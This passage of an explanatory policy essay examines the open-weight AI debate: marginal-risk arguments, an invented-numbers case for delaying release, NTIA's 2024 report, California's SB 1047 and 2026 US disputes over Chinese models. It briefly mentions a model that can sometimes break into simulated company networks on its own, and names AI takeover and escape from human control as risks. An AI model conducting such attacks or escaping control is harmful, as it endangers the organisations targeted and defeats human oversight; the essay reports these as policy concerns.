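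Brooks accepts that open models are easier to misuse and may be impossible to withdraw. But he thinks people put too much faith in the developer's safeguards, because others can also prevent harm. Banks can block suspicious payments, for example, and companies that make synthetic DNA can control who receives it.

In August 2025 he wrote that even the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages". That is no longer a safe assumption for cyberattacks, since Kimi K3.1 Pro can sometimes break into simulated company networks by itself. Strong evidence can also come too late to act on. UK AISI published its results on the model more than a month after Moonshot had published the weights, when a restriction could no longer keep the model from attackers.

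Brooks's essay contains a partial solution. If necessary, he would require frontier developers to obtain outside tests before release, share the findings with bodies such as UK AISI and CAISI, and document their decision. Seger and colleagues want much the same. The two sides disagree mostly about what should happen when the tests are inconclusive.

### What concentrated control costs

Keeping the best models closed can also do damage that is hard to reverse if everyone comes to depend on a few companies. Brooks calls this "digital feudalism", because businesses and public agencies would have to rent essential tools they could not inspect or adapt. By the time he wrote, developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Qwen and 140,000 of Llama.

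In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) similarly argues that science has no open research ecosystem if researchers can reach the frontier only by joining a few secretive laboratories. Cost matters too. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* gives the example of Lindy, an AI assistant whose developers replaced Claude Sonnet with a cheaper open model from DeepSeek.

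The programmer antirez argues that the first serious AI accident is more likely to come from closed laboratories, because they test the newest models. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 lends this some support. But publishing a model's weights would not remove the danger of testing it, so this is a better argument for supervising laboratories than for open release.

Seger and colleagues doubt that open weights spread power as much as supporters hope. Outside developers can adapt a published model, but few can afford to train one, and the original company can add their best improvements to its own products. Open weights also give the public little say in how companies and governments manage AI, so Seger and colleagues suggest citizens' assemblies, more democratic company boards and regulation. But these alternatives require companies or governments to accept limits on their own power,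 while open weights are available now.

### Whether society can prepare instead

In November 2026, three of the researchers behind the 2024 marginal-risk paper announced STABL, a nonprofit that will study how society can adapt to advanced AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want to look beyond aligning models with human aims and preventing dangerous abilities from spreading. They favour many kinds of defence, but call resilience the most neglected and say it "must become central". Resilience means society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, for example by repairing software faster or screening DNA orders.

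Such defences work against models that are already public, as well as stolen models and those from countries with looser rules. They help whichever side is right about the danger of the next release. But some take a long time to build, and some weaknesses are permanent. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes human bodies as "a roughly fixed and very vulnerable attack surface".

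Many advocates of restriction also want resilience. Özcan and colleagues recommend national teams to respond to AI-enabled attacks and training for people who run critical infrastructure, but say these measures must reinforce control over dangerous models, not replace it. The practical disagreement is over whether developers should wait until the defences are ready before releasing a model.

The forum post favours open models in general but would ideally have them lag the frontier by a year or two, so that people could prepare. The actual lag is a matter of months. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* is more relaxed. It puts the lag at about six months and argues that closed models' lead would limit the threat of a takeover by open ones, if the closed models were under control. Its author would rather see how things develop than spend political effort on a ban.

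### When waiting beats release

An example with invented numbers shows what a delay can achieve. Suppose a developer already sells access to a model through an API. The developer can publish the weights now, test the model for six more months and then decide, or keep the model closed for good. The figures below exclude the benefits and harms that the API already brings.

- Open weights would bring $1 billion in benefits, of which a six-month delay would lose $250 million.
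- There is a 1% chance that the model has a dangerous ability, which would cause $80 billion in harm once the weights were public.
- If the ability exists, six months of testing have a 50% chance of finding it, and the developer would then keep the model closed. The tests never raise a false alarm.

Publishing now has an expected value of $200 million, which is the $1 billion benefit minus an expected harm of $800 million (1% of $80 billion). Waiting reduces the expected benefit to $746 million but halves the expected harm to $400 million, so its expected value is $346 million.

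Waiting beats immediate release when:

**chance of danger × chance that waiting reveals it × net loss avoided > cost of waiting**

The net loss avoided is the $80 billion in harm minus the $750 million in benefits that would remain after the delay. The left side is about $396 million, more than the $250 million cost of waiting. The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the third row.

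| Assumption | Publish now | Wait six months | Keep closed | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $200m | $346m | $0 | Wait |
| Testing reveals nothing | $200m | −$50m | $0 | Publish |
| Testing reveals nothing, but defenders use the time to halve the harm | $200m | $350m | $0 | Wait |
| The chance of danger is 0.1% | $920m | $710m | $0 | Publish |
| The chance of danger is 2% | −$600m | −$58m | $0 | Keep closed |
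| An equally dangerous model is already public | $1,000m | $750m | $0 | Publish |

A delay helps only if people use it to learn something or to prepare. The third row also assumes that attackers would otherwise strike before defenders were ready. In the last row, release would probably bring smaller benefits too, because people could use the existing model, but waiting would still gain nothing.

Waiting is valuable because a release cannot be undone. If the developer could recall the weights, it could publish immediately, keep testing and withdraw the model if it found a problem.

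With the other assumptions fixed, publishing now is best if the chance of danger is below about 0.6%, waiting is best between 0.6% and 1.9%, and keeping the model closed is best above 1.9%. Nobody can currently estimate this chance that precisely. Presuming safety means acting as if it is below 0.6%, and presuming danger means acting as if it is higher.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

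Several of these disputes are about facts. Larger trials could measure how much newer models help novices. Developers could record how often extra months of testing uncover a dangerous ability, and researchers could count the safety studies that needed open weights rather than just API access. The chance of an AI takeover is also a factual question, but no experiment is likely to answer it soon, so people will have to act on very different estimates.

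Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same numbers. At a 0.1% chance of danger, the example favours immediate release, but someone who thinks a catastrophe should count ten times as heavily as its dollar cost would prefer to wait. Greenblatt describes open release as "a large tax in blood" in return for an uncertain reduction in a later risk. Someone could accept his estimates but still think it wrong to impose those deaths on people who never agreed to the exchange.

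In the argument over concentrated control, researchers can study whether open weights weaken the largest companies, but they can't determine how much added danger that is worth. People also disagree about who should decide. Greenblatt suggests a representative citizens' assembly as one legitimate option, while Brooks would usually let the developer decide, provided it documents its reasons if regulators require that.

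## How the argument entered US policy

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, which told the Commerce Department to consult the public about powerful models with widely available weights, report on their risks and benefits, and recommend a policy. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the department's agency for telecommunications and internet policy, published the resulting report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, on 30 July 2024. The report based its analysis on marginal risk and advised against restricting such models for the time being.

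### From a workshop to a federal report

The Princeton and Stanford researchers had started work before the order, holding a workshop on responsible and open foundation models in September 2023. Kapoor and colleagues trace their 2024 paper to that workshop. The order gave the researchers an audience in government that was working to a deadline.

In December 2023 ten researchers published the policy brief *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, and nine of them later co-wrote the February paper. The ten recommended comparing open models with closed models and existing technology. They also warned that some proposed rules would be very hard for open developers to follow. For example, a law that made developers liable for every later use of a model would require control that they give up when they publish the weights.

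NTIA cited the brief in a request for public comment that contained more than 50 questions. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, published the request on 26 February 2024, and the researchers released their paper the next day. They were open about their aim, explaining in their announcement that the public's responses would inform NTIA's report, which would "in turn influence U.S. policy". A version of the brief appeared in the journal *Science* in October 2024, too late to affect the report.

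The agency received 332 comments. One came from a group led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, who asked NTIA to consider how much open models increase risk compared with closed models or older technology such as search engines. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and other civil society organisations also supported marginal-risk assessments in a joint letter sent in March.

### NTIA's stricter definition

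In NTIA's *Background*, the chapter that explains its method, the agency defines marginal risks and benefits as those that published weights add to what closed models and other technologies already bring. A risk or benefit has to meet three conditions:

1. It is greater when a model's weights are public than when they are not.
2. It is greater than the risk or benefit from search engines, other existing technology or smaller AI models.
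3. It comes from future open-weight models, over and above those that people can already download.

Kapoor and colleagues let analysts choose a baseline as long as they state it. NTIA applies several baselines at once, so only the risk beyond all of them counts. In the earlier fraud example, open release caused $300,000 more harm than web search alone and $100,000 more than closed models. Under NTIA's definition, only the $100,000 would count, and even that would not count if an equally capable open-weight model were already public.

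The third condition makes sense for a government deciding whether to ban a release, because a ban cannot recall models that are already out. But it also means that each release changes the baseline for judging the next one. NTIA recognized part of this problem and said that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it "wise to distribute an unsafe open model". It did not explain how to stop many small increases in risk from adding up.

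The two texts differ in scope as well:

| | Kapoor and colleagues | NTIA |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | Intentional misuse | Misuse, and also poor oversight or unclear accountability |
| Benefits | Described separately, with no method for weighing them against risk | Part of the definition, and weighed against risk before any restriction |
| Models | Any foundation model with widely available weights | Models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security or public safety |
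| AI escaping human control | Left out as speculative | Called speculative and not analysed in depth |

The executive order set the size limit. Sexual imagery was the researchers' clearest case of marginal risk and the best-documented harm, but the models behind it were too small for the category that NTIA had to report on. The largest version of Stable Diffusion at the time had only about 3 billion parameters. NTIA discussed this abuse anyway, and pointed out that restricting only large models would do nothing about it. The agency also noted that size is a poor measure of ability, since Meta's Llama 3 8B beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks.

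### Influence and agreement

Some of the researchers' influence is easy to trace. NTIA cites the February paper in at least eight endnotes, on subjects that include cyberattacks, sexual imagery and disinformation. It also quotes the comment from Bommasani's group. It defines marginal risk using the same two comparisons, with closed models and with existing technology, and gives the same example, search engines.

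One endnote quotes 17 comments to show that the public generally supported a marginal-risk approach. At least five of the 17 came from organisations or people connected with the paper. Meta, GitHub, CDT and Mozilla's AI company each had at least one employee among the paper's authors, and another comment came from Bommasani's group.

A citation by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security is better evidence that the paper persuaded outsiders. The centre works on biological threats and warned NTIA about open biological models, yet it cited Kapoor and colleagues on the need to consider marginal risk.

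NTIA might have compared open and closed models without help from academics, because the order asked specifically about open-weight models and the agency had to separate their risks from those of AI in general. The researchers probably contributed most by supplying a name for the comparison, a definition and a review of the evidence just as NTIA needed them.

Their influence on the decision not to restrict weights is harder to establish, because many others wanted the same result:

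- **Companies.** GitHub told NTIA that the available evidence "does not substantiate government restrictions". Databricks, which sells tools for building AI, wanted open weights allowed even at the frontier.
- **Earlier US policy.** NTIA describes its approach as following a long tradition of supporting wide access to digital technology.
- **Free speech.** Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have held for open-source software.
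- **Competition with other countries.** NTIA feared that restrictions could drive talent and investment abroad and strengthen America's adversaries.

Competition with China was also an argument for restriction. The Center for a New American Security told NTIA that leading Chinese laboratories had used the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama to build similarly capable models. The agency does not rank its reasons in the report, so it is unclear which were decisive.

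### What the cautious comments asked for

The Transformative Futures Institute wanted developers to offer models through APIs or other controlled access, so that they could block misuse and keep testing. OpenAI gave an example. Together with Microsoft, it had found government-backed hackers abusing GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 and cut them off, which it said would have been impossible if the weights had been public. OpenAI sells access to closed models and so had an interest in this argument, but it did compare open and closed release, which Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies had not done.

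Johns Hopkins reported that less than a month after the release of Evo, an open model trained on DNA, someone had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. Johns Hopkins concluded that a developer's decision to leave out a dangerous ability is "far from final" once the weights are public. Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit, reported that offenders were already using open models to make sexual images of children.

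Commenters also disagreed about how soon open models would catch up with closed ones. The Center for AI Policy estimated a lag of about 18 months, and the company Unlearn.AI estimated six months to a year. Meta thought no general estimate was possible. NTIA called this lag the "policymaking runway", because a restriction works best before an ability appears in an open-weight model. By July 2026 UK AISI estimated the lag in cyberattack ability at four to seven months.

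NTIA used these comments as evidence of risk but did not adopt the Transformative Futures Institute's preference for making controlled access the default. It listed controlled access among the measures a future government might take.

### A plan to watch and prepare

The agency considered three policies: restricting weights, monitoring the models and preparing to act, or accepting and promoting openness. It chose monitoring, concluding that the evidence was not sufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

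NTIA divided the work into three steps. The government would collect evidence through research, audits and tests, then compare it with thresholds set in advance. If a risk crossed its threshold, officials would consider acting. They could restrict a model's weights or require a licence before release, but they could also leave the model alone and tighten access to dangerous materials or improve email filters.

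An appendix illustrates the method with a model that helps someone build a weapon. The response depends on how much training the person needs and where they can get the materials. If people with a specialised master's degree could do it with materials from an unregulated specialist supplier, officials should consider restricting either the models or the materials. If the supplier were heavily regulated, they could choose not to act. If an average person could do it despite heavy regulation of the materials, the appendix suggests restricting the models. NTIA offers this only as an example of how to turn an estimate of uplift into a decision.

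Kapoor and colleagues had made some of the same recommendations. They wanted governments to fund independent research into risk and, if a marginal risk proved significant, to consider measures such as strengthening likely targets. They also wanted officials to justify any heavy burden on open developers. NTIA agreed that restricting access should require significant evidence, which leaves the burden of proof mostly with those who want restrictions. But it went further by suggesting compulsory audits in some cases, tests before the release of certain models' weights, and possible limits on weights.

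NTIA acknowledged two weaknesses in the plan. The government could not yet monitor or respond to many of the risks, and proof of a serious danger might come only after developers had released the models. NTIA's partial answer was to test the best closed models, because their abilities give early warning of what open models will be able to do later.

NTIA's publicity was more enthusiastic than its findings. The agency announced the report under the headline "NTIA Supports Open Models to Promote AI Innovation" (NTIA, 2024). New America's Open Technology Institute, which had asked for a focus on marginal risk, welcomed the report the same day in *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance* (2024).

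### Who wrote and paid for the 2024 paper

The paper's 25 authors came from 16 organisations. The table counts each author once, although a few had more than one affiliation.

| Type of organisation | Authors |
|---|---|
| Universities and research institutes | Stanford 5, Princeton 3, MIT 2, and one each from Georgetown, Berkeley, the Australian National University and the Institute for Advanced Study |
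| Companies | One each from Meta, GitHub, Hugging Face and Mozilla AI |
| Nonprofits and think tanks | EleutherAI 2, CDT 2, and one each from the Open Source Initiative, Humane Intelligence and the Brookings Institution |

Seven of the 25 worked for organisations that build, host or promote open models or open-source software, not counting Percy Liang of Stanford, a co-founder of Together AI.

Kapoor and colleagues report funding from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a grant programme at Stanford HAI, and the AI2050 programme at Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic organisation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. None of these is a company that publishes models, so the clearest conflicts of interest come from the authors' jobs rather than the grants.

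A critic could reasonably object that people with a stake in openness helped decide what counts as evidence against it. The paper supports this concern somewhat by recommending that government-funded research on open models be kept independent of developers' interests. Stefano Maffulli, its author from the Open Source Initiative, also used it for advocacy. In the Initiative's *New risk assessment framework offers clarity for open AI models*, he presented it as a balance to the case against open models and hoped for a debate about today's risks rather than "hypothetical, future scenarios".

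These interests do not make the framework wrong. The researchers still found considerable marginal risk in sexual imagery, and they received feedback from outsiders such as Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board. But their judgement that the evidence for other risks was weak deserves the same scrutiny as a closed developer's similar judgement about its own safeguards.

### California's SB 1047

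While NTIA was preparing its report, California's legislature was debating SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that put more of the burden on developers. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used an enormous amount of computing power. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and similarly severe harm, and be able to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that didn't comply.

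Fei-Fei Li, a co-founder of Stanford HAI, opposed the bill in *Fortune* in August 2024. She argued that it would hold developers responsible for what others did with their models, discourage them from publishing weights and leave academics with fewer models to study. Andrew Ng, an adjunct professor at Stanford, also campaigned against it and wanted laws to regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

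Li's argument about liability closely resembles the one in the 2023 policy brief. Her objection to the shutdown rule was weaker, because Wiener had amended the bill so that the rule did not apply to copies outside the developer's control. She also had a commercial interest in AI regulation. Her company, World Labs, had raised money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, a leading opponent of the bill.

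Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Neither objection depends on comparing open and closed models, so the veto is poor evidence that the marginal-risk argument had persuaded him.

Stanford had a clearer influence on the law that followed. Newsom asked Li and two other experts to advise on new rules. Their report, which Bommasani helped to write, came out in June 2025 and emphasised transparency. Three months later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks.

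### Federal support under a new president

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office in January 2025, less than six months after NTIA proposed its monitoring plan. The federal government continued to favour open-weight models, but for different reasons.

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which encouraged open-source and open-weight AI and left the decision to release a model to its developer. The plan cited the value of open models to startups, researchers and businesses with sensitive data, and the possibility that American ones might become a global standard. It called for NTIA to help smaller businesses adopt open models and assigned CAISI to test advanced systems for national security risks.

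The plan supports openness, as the academics do, but mainly to promote innovation and American influence. Those goals give a government little reason to support Chinese open models.

### The dispute over Chinese models in 2026

That difference became important in July 2026, when Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and officials accused the company of copying Claude. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and a trade blacklist, and suggested making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to Huxiu's *微软等25家机构联名公开信支持开放权重AI模型* (2026).

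Many American companies depend on those models because they are cheap. The Little Tech Association, a group of nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies, asked the White House and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick not to restrict access to the models, according to *No Barriers Can Stop Open-source AI Tide* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily.

On 24 July Microsoft published a joint letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". It had 25 signatories at first, 32 later that day and, by Microsoft's count, more than 270 by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits*. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) lists Nvidia, Meta, GitHub, Hugging Face and Mozilla among the signatories. OpenAI, which had told NTIA in 2024 about the advantages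 of keeping weights private, was not on the first list but soon signed.

The signatories admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but gave three main reasons against a ban. They argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They also argued that distillation is a common technique, so the government should target unlawful copying instead of restricting the method.

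The second reason resembles the warning by Kapoor and colleagues against assuming that closed models are safer. But they also asked for evidence about each kind of misuse, which a general case for openness cannot supply. By July 2026, British and US tests of Kimi K3 had produced such evidence for cyberattacks.

Huxiu also notes that the letter promotes cheaper, specialised models as a substitute for expensive closed ones, which would suit many of the companies that signed. It found some double counting, since the lobby group American Innovators Network signed alongside Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, the two investment firms that had led its creation. The article adds that the letter never mentions China, although Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, describes it as a warning that restrictions would drive more users to Chinese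 systems.

### Where federal policy stands

On 4 August the White House showed leading AI companies a framework for testing new models before release. An order Trump signed in June lets the government examine certain models in the 30 days before their release. Companies take part voluntarily, and the White House does not plan to publish the framework, according to Hess (2026) in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*.

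The framework leaves out American open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) cites people familiar with the framework as saying that the review covers only closed American models with the most advanced cyberattack abilities. Open-weight models could be included later if they make a breakthrough.

The exemption is hard to justify by marginal risk, because testing an open-weight model is most useful before release. NTIA recommended such tests for some models in 2024. The government can reply that American open-weight models trail the closed models it reviews, so it will learn about new dangers from the closed models first. That warning helps only if officials act on it before a similar open-weight model comes out.

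The White House has not given open-weight AI special status either. In August, Stan (2026) reported in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that open-weight AI is missing from a list of 15 technologies critical to national security.

The US government had not imposed a general ban on Chinese models by 15 October. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, found that the government had not put their developers on its trade blacklist over distillation or issued a comprehensive policy on the practice. Instead, the US response combined bans on government purchases, technical defences by companies such as Anthropic, and support for American competitors.

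A blacklist could make it harder for a Chinese developer to do business with American companies, but it would not delete the copies of the developer's models that people already have. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risks if the government applies them at the right chokepoints.
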